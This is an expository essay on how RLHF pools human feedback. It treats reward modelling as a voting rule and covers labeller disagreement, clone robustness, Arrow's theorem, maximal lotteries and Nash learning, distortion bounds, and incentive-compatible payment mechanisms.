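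The scale of the utilities is also arbitrary, because they are measured relative to the noise. Doubling all the utilities and the noise together leaves every choice probability unchanged. Careful labellers comparing options with a small difference in utility and hasty labellers comparing options with a large one can therefore both choose the better option 75% of the time.

Both gaps matter when developers combine scores from different people. The earlier comparison of welfare functions used the outcomes (9,1) and (4,4). Adding 10 to all of the second person's utilities wouldn't change any of her choices, but it would turn the outcomes into (9,11) and (4,14). The sum would still favour the first outcome, by 20 to 18, but the minimum and the product would switch from favouring the second to favouring the first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues,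 2025) proves that under weak conditions only sums, weighted or unweighted, give a ranking that doesn't depend on such shifts. The paper uses the plain average, but notes that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

The average still depends on the units of utility. If the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, it assigns larger utilities to a labeller who answers consistently than to one who wavers. The consistent labeller then counts for more in the average, though she may only have been more patient.

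### Two buses and many paraphrases

Luce's rule implies that the relative popularity of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and McFadden's example of two buses shows how it can fail.

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and nobody cares about the color. In the model, the car, the red bus and the blue bus are equally attractive, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each and that driving will fall from 50% to 33%. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split between red and blue. The model is wrong because it treats the noise as independent across options, when anything that puts a commuter off the red bus today will also put her off the blue one. Economists including McFadden later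 developed models that group similar options together.

The problem takes a different form in RLHF because labellers usually compare only two answers at a time. If all labellers had the same utilities, a duplicate answer would do no harm, because one set of scores would fit every win rate. When labellers disagree, there may be no such set. The fitted scores are then a compromise that voting theorists can describe exactly, and an answer that appears in more comparisons influences it more.

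In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give an example with three groups of labellers, which they later turned into an experiment about descriptions of Paris. The three descriptions are about romance, art and food. Romance beats art 64% of the time, art beats food 64%, and food beats romance 55%. The standard method ranks the descriptions by their average win rate. The table shows the effect of adding a second copy of the food description.

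| Answer | Average win rate | With a second food answer |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54% | 51% |
| Art | 50% | 55% |
| Food | 46% | 47% |

Art takes first place although no labeller has changed her mind. It usually beats food, and now it meets food twice.

Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas, and that the number of paraphrases of each idea partly reflects how the developers sampled and filtered the answers. Developers can merge exact copies, but answers that differ by one adjective are harder to catch.

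The mix of answers being compared can change the ranking even without copies. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how different groups of respondents valued the options. They then calculated how the standard method would rank the options if some appeared in comparisons more often than others. For 306 questions, or 20%, some change in the mix altered the ranking, and for 136 it altered the top choice. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough.

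Procaccia and colleagues repair the method by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. For example, if the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, in order, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy next to the third answer changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third answer and its copy share the remaining 0.42. They prove that the effect of a copy on the fitted rewards becomes arbitrarily small as the copy gets closer to the original, provided that labellers' utilities change smoothly across the space.

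In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions of Paris and simulated the labellers. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons had descriptions focused on romance, art and food, and a second added descriptions focused on restaurants. With the standard method, this addition changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art, as in the table. With the weighted method, the average reward for each topic stayed roughly the same.

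The experiment included clones by design, so it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, whereas a freshly generated answer often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping answers into clusters first.

The repair also requires someone to decide which answers count as similar. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the designer's work from finding duplicates to choosing a measure of distance. Under a poorly chosen measure, "take these pills together" and "never take these pills together" might count as similar. Because the weights measure how isolated an answer is, a bizarre answer that no user would want may also get a large weight.

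### When labellers differ

Luce's theory was about individual choice, whereas RLHF treats labellers as interchangeable. This can hide large differences in what people want.

Two populations can produce the same win rate even when their average utilities differ greatly, as an example adapted from a proof by Procaccia and colleagues shows. In one population, everybody values b above a by 0.69. In another, half the people value b above a by 6.9, and the other half value a above b by 0.69. In both, b wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but the average gap in favour of b is 0.69 in the first population and about 3.1 in the second. If the people who prefer b in the second population preferred it even more strongly, the win rate would barely change, because they already choose b almost every time. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, no method can recover the average utility from such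 data, however many people take part. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) similarly concludes that standard fitting gives too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

An even split between two answers is also ambiguous. Each labeller may be picking at random, half may firmly prefer each answer, or all may consider the answers equal but have to choose one. A developer should respond differently in each case, for example by averaging out random noise, offering different answers to the two firm camps, or asking a further question when people see a tie. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no one can distinguish these cases using only anonymous forced choices.

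They propose asking some labellers the same question twice and adding a button for ties. If two different people disagree half the time but nobody ever disagrees with herself, the labellers form two firm camps. If people disagree with themselves as often as with others, there are no camps. The tie button separates noise from indifference. In simulations, only using both reliably identified camps, noise and indifference. The proof assumes that labellers answer afresh the second time, so one who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look more certain than she is.

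Shirali and colleagues also use repeated labels to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the second population above, the wide spread of utility gaps pulled the win rate well below what the average gap alone would produce. A developer who knows the spread can partly undo this effect. She can't estimate the spread reliably from anonymous labels, but she can from pairs of labels given by the same person, because these show how one person's choices are correlated. The correction is approximate and works less well when people differ greatly.

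Developers can learn the exact average utility across user types if they can get a label from every type on every pair of answers. They keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose two types value answer *a* above answer *b* by *g* and *h*. The odds that both choose *a*, relative to both choosing *b*, are exp(*g*) × exp(*h*) = exp(*g* + *h*). Half the logarithm of these odds is the average of the two gaps.

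Ignoring every pair on which the types disagree wastes a lot of data. With ten types and two evenly matched answers, all ten agree about once in 512 tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct method like DPO must ignore all of these pairs if it is to be sure of finding the best policy given enough data. The alternative, fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

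They tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B, an open model, with three artificial types of labeler who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model ranked 89.6% of answer pairs in the same order as the true average utility, and the agreement method raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The agreement method used more labels per pair than the standard one because they sampled labels for each pair until all three types agreed.

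These methods require data on each labeller's type, or at least on which labels came from the same person. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) try to infer the types instead, using an algorithm that alternates between estimating each labeller's type and training a model for each type. They argue that choices between two answers don't provide enough information to identify the types and that labellers should compare three. Shirali and colleagues object that the algorithm is complex and has no guarantees. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough if utilities depend on an answer's features in a simple way, and the time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

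### The objection to preferences

Better statistics can't help if preferences are the wrong thing to estimate. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix people's values with their impulses, their addictions and the pressures on them. For example, a woman who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and her choices look the same either way. Economists have proposed corrections, such as excluding choices that people make while addicted or biased. But somebody has to decide what counts as an addiction or a bias. Edelman and colleagues argue that this takes a theory of what is good for people, which can't be derived from any set of choices.

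A preference ordering also leaves out reasons. One group may want to protect free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech because it threatens people's safety. They could discuss these reasons and perhaps find a policy that serves both aims. A reward model fitted to their choices records only that they rank the options differently, as it would if one group preferred tea and the other coffee. It therefore gives little guidance on a new case, where considering the reasons might lead to an answer that neither group has thought of.

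Edelman and colleagues add that researchers already rely on a theory of value when they choose what to ask. To find out whether someone values integrity, researchers have to offer her choices between, say, honesty and kindness, and they would not think to offer them without some idea of what integrity is.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They also argue that an AI system should follow standards that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, and that suit the system's social role, such as that of an assistant.

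Edelman and colleagues want to replace preferences with "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. Such a model would restrict what can count as a value, somewhat as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values anyone should hold. One version describes a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing. Another models how people reason about which rules they could all accept. An assistant built this way might determine that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

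Edelman and colleagues think early work shows the approach is viable, but they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also criticize written principles of the kind used in Constitutional AI, because plain text leaves open what a value is and how it applies to new cases. Their own proposal will need an equally careful test. The obvious way to check whether a system has found what a user really cares about is to show her two descriptions and ask which fits her better.

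Preferences have a better practical record. Edelman and colleagues themselves list kidney exchanges and school choice among the systems built on preferences, and a school-choice system can place children well without information on why their parents like a school. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where labellers largely agree. The formula also doesn't require *u* to measure desire. Developers can ask which answer is more honest, or which one the labeller would endorse after thinking it over, and fit the same formula to the replies.

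Shirali and colleagues defend a modest version of this view. They treat a policy trained on preferences as a tool for making decisions, and say nobody should take it as a true representation of what the population values. That seems reasonable when people can judge an answer by looking at it, as when a user compares two spreadsheet formulas and can see which one works. It seems much less reasonable when a lonely user consistently prefers the more flattering of two replies. Her choices would fit the model very well, and she would make the same ones if asked again.

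## Voting theory and the pooling of human feedback

When labellers disagree about which answer is better, a reward model still gives each answer a single score. Fitting the model is therefore a kind of election, with answers as candidates and comparisons as ballots. More than two centuries of voting theory help show which voting rule RLHF uses, where that rule fails and what could replace it.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

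*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If everyone compares every pair, each colour takes part in ten comparisons. Red wins 7 of them (five against green and two against blue), blue wins 6 and green wins 2.

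The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, ranks candidates by their number of pairwise wins. Red wins under this rule, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

A reward model fitted to the same comparisons scores red at 1.55, blue at 1.24 and green at 0, which puts them in the same order. The table compares the model's predictions with what the five people chose.

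| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Red beats blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong, and the one for red against blue has the wrong winner. But each option's average win rate is exactly right. Red wins 70% of its comparisons in both columns, blue 60% and green 20%.

Maximum likelihood always produces this match. If the model predicted fewer wins for red than red actually had, raising red's score a little would make the observed choices more probable, so the likelihood would not yet be at its maximum. Because all the answers are compared against the same set of alternatives, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The answer with the most actual wins therefore has the highest score.

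The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the matching condition for tournament results in 1929. Halpern and colleagues trace the result from there to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who restated it for RLHF. It holds exactly when there are plenty of comparisons and each answer can take any score. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up using the Borda count even if they never meant to take a position on how to weigh people's views.

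Red's lead after training depends on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. If that model names each colour a third of the time, training with a standard-strength penalty raises red to 51% and blue to 38%. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, red rises to 95%.

Red may be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, while two people rank blue last. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. Which colour does more good depends on how strongly the five people feel, which their rankings don't show.

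### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule for three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, unless it simply copies one person's ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
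2. It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The fourth condition is the voting version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. A reward model always meets the second, because numerical scores can't form a cycle. The Borda count also meets the first and third, so it must fail the fourth. In the colour example, if people compare only red and blue, blue wins three votes to two and gets the higher score. Adding green puts red on top, although everyone ranks green below red and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

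Arrow's theorem leaves a lot open. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a voting rule has to relax the fourth condition, and many sensible rules do. But these rules can disagree. The paper gives an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs uses the majority for each pair of options. These majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and elects B.

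The theorem is also about rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that adds up utilities, if somebody can measure them on a common scale. Some questions never produce cycles. For example, when an office votes on its thermostat and everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite, the middle favourite beats every other setting.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose deliberately whom they ask for feedback, what form the answers take and which voting rule combines them. They suggest recruiting people with methods such as those used to select representative citizens' assemblies, instead of relying on whoever signs up for labelling work. They also want feedback to be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative but hard to train on. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for people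 and usable in training, but would reveal nothing about their values.

### Rewards that reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't give each answer whatever score fits best, because changing one score also changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. They ask whether the fitted rewards still satisfy two axioms, the voting theorist's term for basic requirements on a rule:

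- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some choice of weights would rank every pair of answers as the majority does, the fitted rewards produce that ranking.

They prove that the standard method can violate both, even if it has every labeller's complete ranking. The same is true of any method that fits the weights by minimising a convex penalty for disagreeing with labellers, which covers most methods in use.

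Suppose, for example, that the features are detail and warmth. Two-thirds of labellers value an answer at its detail plus its warmth, and one-third at its warmth minus its detail. Labellers always choose the answer they value more.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to two-thirds | Value to one-third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8 | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0.94 |
| Friendly guide | 6 | 1 | 7 | −5 | 0.47 |
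| One-liner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the labellers like warmth to the same degree, yet the weights that best fit their choices are 0.12 for detail and −0.23 for warmth. Each answer beats the next one down by two to one, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, which puts the guide at 0.47. The guide has three-quarters of the manual's detail, so detail alone would give it a score of 0.70. The only way to lower that to 0.47 is to penalise the guide's warmth.

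If the developers add a copy of the one-liner with 0.1 more warmth to the comparisons and refit the weights, the weight on warmth is still about −0.05. The copy therefore scores lower than the original, even though everyone prefers the copy. This violates both axioms, since equal positive weights on detail and warmth would have ranked all four answers as the majority does.

Ge and colleagues first try fitting the reward to the majority's choice in each pair instead of to individual choices. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that any rule using only those majority choices must sometimes violate Pareto optimality when rewards are linear.

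Their solution adapts the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority. The adapted rule considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that come first in at least one of these rankings, it picks the one with the highest Copeland count, then fills each later place in the same way. In the example, the order is the manual, the guide, the warmer one-liner and the original. The rule satisfies both axioms, and a computer can apply it reasonably fast by solving a series of small optimisation problems.

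Ge and colleagues present this as theory and don't claim it would outperform RLHF. One obstacle is that the rule determines only the order of the rewards, while training also depends on the gaps between them, so someone would still have to decide how much better the manual is than the guide.

Another doubt is whether unanimity matters when thousands of labellers almost never all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, respond by treating written principles as the voters. A handful of principles in Constitutional AI, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, may well all favour the same one of two answers, and a reward model that then prefers the other is clearly wrong.

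Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that a reward more complex than a weighted sum can still violate Pareto optimality. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with a limit on the size of their parameters, even with only two features and three voters. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

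These theorems show that violations can occur, but not how often. For each model size, some set of comparisons causes a violation, but a large enough model could fit that set by giving each answer its own score. It would then rank the answers by Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference.

In the example, the answers differ far more in detail than in warmth, so a wrong weight on warmth barely worsens the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting a weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and the two answers always differ by the same amount. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough on its own. They suggest that developers check their data for neglected directions, rescale the differences and give more weight to rare kinds of comparison.

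Majority consistency can still fail with such ideal data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is always desirable. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% another, it requires the reward to follow the first group entirely, and to switch to the second if a few people change sides. A compromise between the two sets of weights may be better.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

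A rule can avoid breaking a cycle arbitrarily by choosing a lottery over the answers. Suppose two players each pick an answer and a random voter decides which is better. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that no opponent can beat more than half the time, counting ties as half a win. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

With the 23 voters, the maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Against an opponent who always picks A, the lottery's average margin is (7 × −1 + 1 × 7)/11 = 0, because B loses to A by one vote and C beats A by seven. The average margins against B and C are also zero.

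When one answer beats every other answer by majority, the lottery always picks it. Voting theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner. Blue is one in the colour example, so the lottery picks blue whether or not green is an option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

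Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the same game to language models. Developers fit a preference model that compares two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. Because it doesn't reduce each answer to a score, its predictions can contain cycles. The language model then trains against opponents based on its own recent versions, and receives a higher reward when its answers are likely to be preferred to theirs. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Developers usually penalise both players for drifting from the original model. Without that penalty, the equilibrium for each prompt is the maximal lottery.

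If the preference model is accurate and training reaches the equilibrium, people will, on average, prefer the trained model's answers to any other model's at least half the time. These conditions are hard to ensure for open-ended text.

The drawback is that the answer is chosen at random, so two users who ask the same question may get different answers. In the example with 23 voters, one user in eleven would get C. Language models already generate text partly at random, so this is less of a change than it would be for an election. Conitzer and colleagues see some merit in randomness for controversial questions, where giving everyone the same answer would always leave out the same considerations. They also mention voting rules that select several answers, which a chatbot could present together. Presenting several answers seems better for a medical question, where the user needs to know about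 disagreement that a random draw would hide.

A maximal lottery also doesn't choose answers in proportion to their support. In the colour example, 40% of people prefer red to blue, but the lottery never picks red. It randomises only when every answer loses a majority vote to some other answer. If 51% of the labellers always vote together, they decide every answer, no matter how much more the other labellers care.

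### How much utility a voting rule can lose

Computer scientists use a rule's distortion to measure how much utility can be lost by ignoring strength of feeling. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people could end up with a third of the utility they might have had.

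In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate the distortion of RLHF and Nash learning. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes her more likely to choose the answer she values more. If one answer is worth 1 to her and another is worth 0, she picks the first about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% of the time at β = 5.

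Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes one anonymous comparison, because average utility can't be worked out from such data. Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The average utility of *a* is 0.2, against 0.08 for any other answer. But *a* wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the first group chooses it 99% of the time and the second 38%. The other answers also tie with one another, so no method can tell which answer is *a*, and with many answers a guess will almost certainly miss it. Average utility is then lower than it could have been by a factor of 2.5.

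Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β)/(1 − *e*^−β) from such data, which is about β/2 when β is large. Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. Without a penalty or limit on drifting from the original model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this bound.

| β | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
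|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true worst case lies between the two columns. Gölz and colleagues show that it is always worse than Nash learning's, and at least about β when β is large. The difference is small when labellers' choices are noisy. At β = 1, RLHF guarantees at least 85% of the best average utility, and Nash learning at least 92%.

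The same analysis applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. When β is large, another listed model could be about β times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

Developers limit how far training can move a model from the original, and this makes RLHF's worst case much worse. The proof uses three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. To illustrate it with β = 10, suppose nearly everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, while three people in 10,000 value *b* at 1 and the other two answers at 0. The original model almost never produces *c*, and the limit prevents training from changing that, so the choice is effectively between *a* and *b*. On average, people value *a* about 330 times as much as *b*.

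But suppose *c* appears in the comparisons 10,000 times as often as *a* or *b*, perhaps because developers reused comparisons of answers from a stronger model. The scores of *a* and *b* then depend almost entirely on how often each beats *c*. Answer *b* beats *c* about 3.5 times in 10,000, because a few people favour it, and *a* only 2.7 times. The reward model therefore scores *b* higher, and training moves the language model towards it.

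In examples of this kind, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β. If developers choose the two answers in each comparison together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same limit in all these cases, because its opponent in the game could choose that policy, so the equilibrium has to hold up against it.

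RLHF's defenders can point out that the exponential result needs comparisons that look very different from what the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when developers draw the compared answers from that model, and know only that it can be at least about β. Collecting fresh comparisons of the model's own answers may therefore remove much of the danger without a new voting rule. Distortion also describes the worst-case population. It takes average utility as the goal, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off users would need a different test.

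### Majority rule in practice

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They simulated people with fixed preferences among red, green and blue, and generated 2,048 comparisons for each test. They then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a method related to Nash learning.

| Simulated preferences | RLHF | Self-play |
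|---|---|---|
| The five people above | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | Always green | About a third each |

The three colours were tied in the last test, so the choice of green was an accident of training. The results match the theory closely, but the task had one prompt, three one-word answers and no real people. The experiment shows that the methods follow their voting rules when almost no generalisation is needed. It did not test whether users would prefer the longer answers of a model trained this way.

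According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects also apply majority rule to their data, collecting several labels for a pair of answers and keeping only the majority's choice. A reward model fitted to these majority labels ranks answers by the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. In the colour example, blue then beats red and green outright and moves from second place to first.

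## Getting truthful feedback from people with a stake

The voting rules described so far assume that people report their preferences honestly, but people who know their feedback will steer a model may have reason to exaggerate.

Suppose three hospital departments share a chatbot, and its developer has to choose between two policies, A and B. Department 1 values A at 5 and B at 0. Departments 2 and 3 each value A at 0 and B at 2. The developer asks for ratings and picks the policy with the higher average. If everyone is honest, A wins by 1.67 to 1.33. If department 2 claims that B is worth 6 to it, B's average rises to 2.67 and B wins. Department 2 is better off by 2, but the total value to the three departments falls from 5 to 4. Department 1 might then claim that A is worth 20, and soon the developer could learn nothing from the ratings.

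Labellers who only choose between pairs of answers can exaggerate too. If someone who would honestly pick one answer over another 75% of the time instead picks it 95% of the time, the fitted utility gap between the two rises from 1.1 to 2.9.

She can also lie about the order of her preferences. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red wins the Borda count with 7 pairwise wins to blue's 6. The three people who like blue best rank red second. If two of them pretend to like red least, red drops to 5 wins and blue comes first. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF's connection to the Borda count can give labellers an incentive to lie in this way.

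### The limits of truthful voting

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a better voting rule can't, in general, remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite.

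Relaxing the theorem's conditions gives some ways around it. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. Choosing the median thermostat setting is strategyproof because everyone prefers settings closer to their own favourite, which rules out many rankings. Letting a randomly drawn voter decide also removes any reason to lie, though everyone else may hate the result. The designer can also charge money, which lets her account for how strongly people feel.

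The revelation principle simplifies the search for such mechanisms. It states that any result a mechanism achieves when people behave strategically can also be achieved by one in which people report their preferences and have no reason to lie. Suppose two people make sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays her bid. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each does best to bid half her value if the other does the same, so someone who values the painting at 80 bids 40. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and charge the winner half of what she reports. Each bidder then does best to report her true value if the other does, because the auctioneer does the halving, and the same person wins at the same price.

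*Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls the revelation principle a "free lunch" because a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms. But the principle doesn't make more results achievable, so it doesn't get around Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. It also assumes that people can report everything relevant about their preferences, which is difficult when the options are all the texts a model might write.

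### Charging people for their influence

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, uses payments to make truthful reporting each participant's best choice. It picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others.

| | Everyone is honest | Department 2 claims 6 for B |
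|---|---|---|
| Reported total for A | 5 | 5 |
| Reported total for B | 4 | 8 |
| Winner | A | B |
| Who pays | Department 1 pays 4 | Department 2 pays 3 |
| Payer's true gain | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

In the honest case, departments 2 and 3 would have had B, worth 4 to them, if department 1 had not taken part. Because department 1 takes part, they get nothing, so it pays 4. In the second case, departments 1 and 3 would have had A, worth 5 to them, without department 2. Because department 2 takes part, they get B, worth 2 to them, so department 2 pays 3 for an option worth only 2 to it.

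In general, a participant's gain is its own value for the winning option, plus the others' reported value for that option, minus the value the others would have had without this participant. Its report can't change the last term, so it wants the option with the highest sum of the first two. The mechanism picks that option if the participant reports honestly, so lying can't increase its gain.

VCG protects against individual liars, but not against groups that lie together. If departments 2 and 3 both claim 6 for B, B would still win if either claim were removed, so neither department changes the result on its own and neither pays anything. Department 2 could do the same alone by registering under two names. The mechanism also measures value by what participants are willing to pay, so a department with a large budget has more influence than one with a small budget and equally strong needs.

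### Payments for a shared model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to the case of a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The company trains the language model to maximise the sum of the groups' rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

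Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, almost any group can gain by lying. A group that likes some answers more than others, but sees at least a little value in all of them, can understate the value of its least favourite. Training then makes that answer less likely and the group's preferred answers more likely, whatever the other groups report.

The payments follow the VCG formula, with the penalty for drifting counted in what the others lose. For common forms of the penalty, any other payments that make honesty optimal can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. This leaves the company little freedom to design a simpler scheme. The method depends on adding up the groups' values, so it doesn't work for a company that wants to maximise the product of utilities or help the worst-off group.

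To calculate what a group owes, the company has to know which model it would have trained without that group. With ten groups, this means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The company can compare the final model with intermediate versions saved during the main run. This requires no extra training, but a group's report influences those versions, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.
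- It can do the extra runs but stop them early. Honesty remains optimal, but the company may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

Measurement errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the company misreads each reward by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a group of ten people can gain at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1 by lying about its preferences. The most the group could get from any model is 10.

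Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted high-quality ones. One group either overstated its size or exaggerated how much its preferences differed from the other's. Both lies got it a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than it gained, so it did best by reporting truthfully in every case.

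The groups in these tests were reward models, not people. To save computing, the researchers chose the best model from a fixed list of blends. VCG makes honesty optimal whenever it picks the best option from a fixed list, so the tests were bound to show this. They are more useful as evidence that groups gain by lying when they aren't charged.

### Auctions over generated text

Advertisers have a stake in what a chatbot writes and are used to paying for influence. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) considers a resort and an airline that want to appear in the same AI-written advertisement. Each has its own language model and submits a bid. The auction mixes the two models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) in proportion to the bids, draws a token and repeats.

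Suppose the next word will be "stay" or "fly". The resort's model gives "stay" a probability of 80%, and the airline's model gives it 20%. If the resort bids 3 and the airline bids 1, the mixture gives "stay" a probability of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. Raising a bid always moves the mixture closer to the bidder's model.

The payments resemble those in a second-price auction, where the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have won. In the example, the auction can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "stay" if the number is below 0.65. If the number is 0.5, any bid above 1 would have got the resort "stay", so the resort pays 1. If the number is 0.1, the resort would have got "stay" without bidding, so it pays nothing.

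In a demonstration with a publicly available model, the text shifted smoothly from promoting one advertiser to promoting the other as the bids changed, and intermediate bids produced a joint advertisement. But the auction assumes that each advertiser submits its real model. Dütting and colleagues think an advertiser would struggle to manipulate the probabilities of individual tokens to its advantage. They ask advertisers for bids instead of full preferences because nobody could realistically put a value on every probability distribution over tokens.

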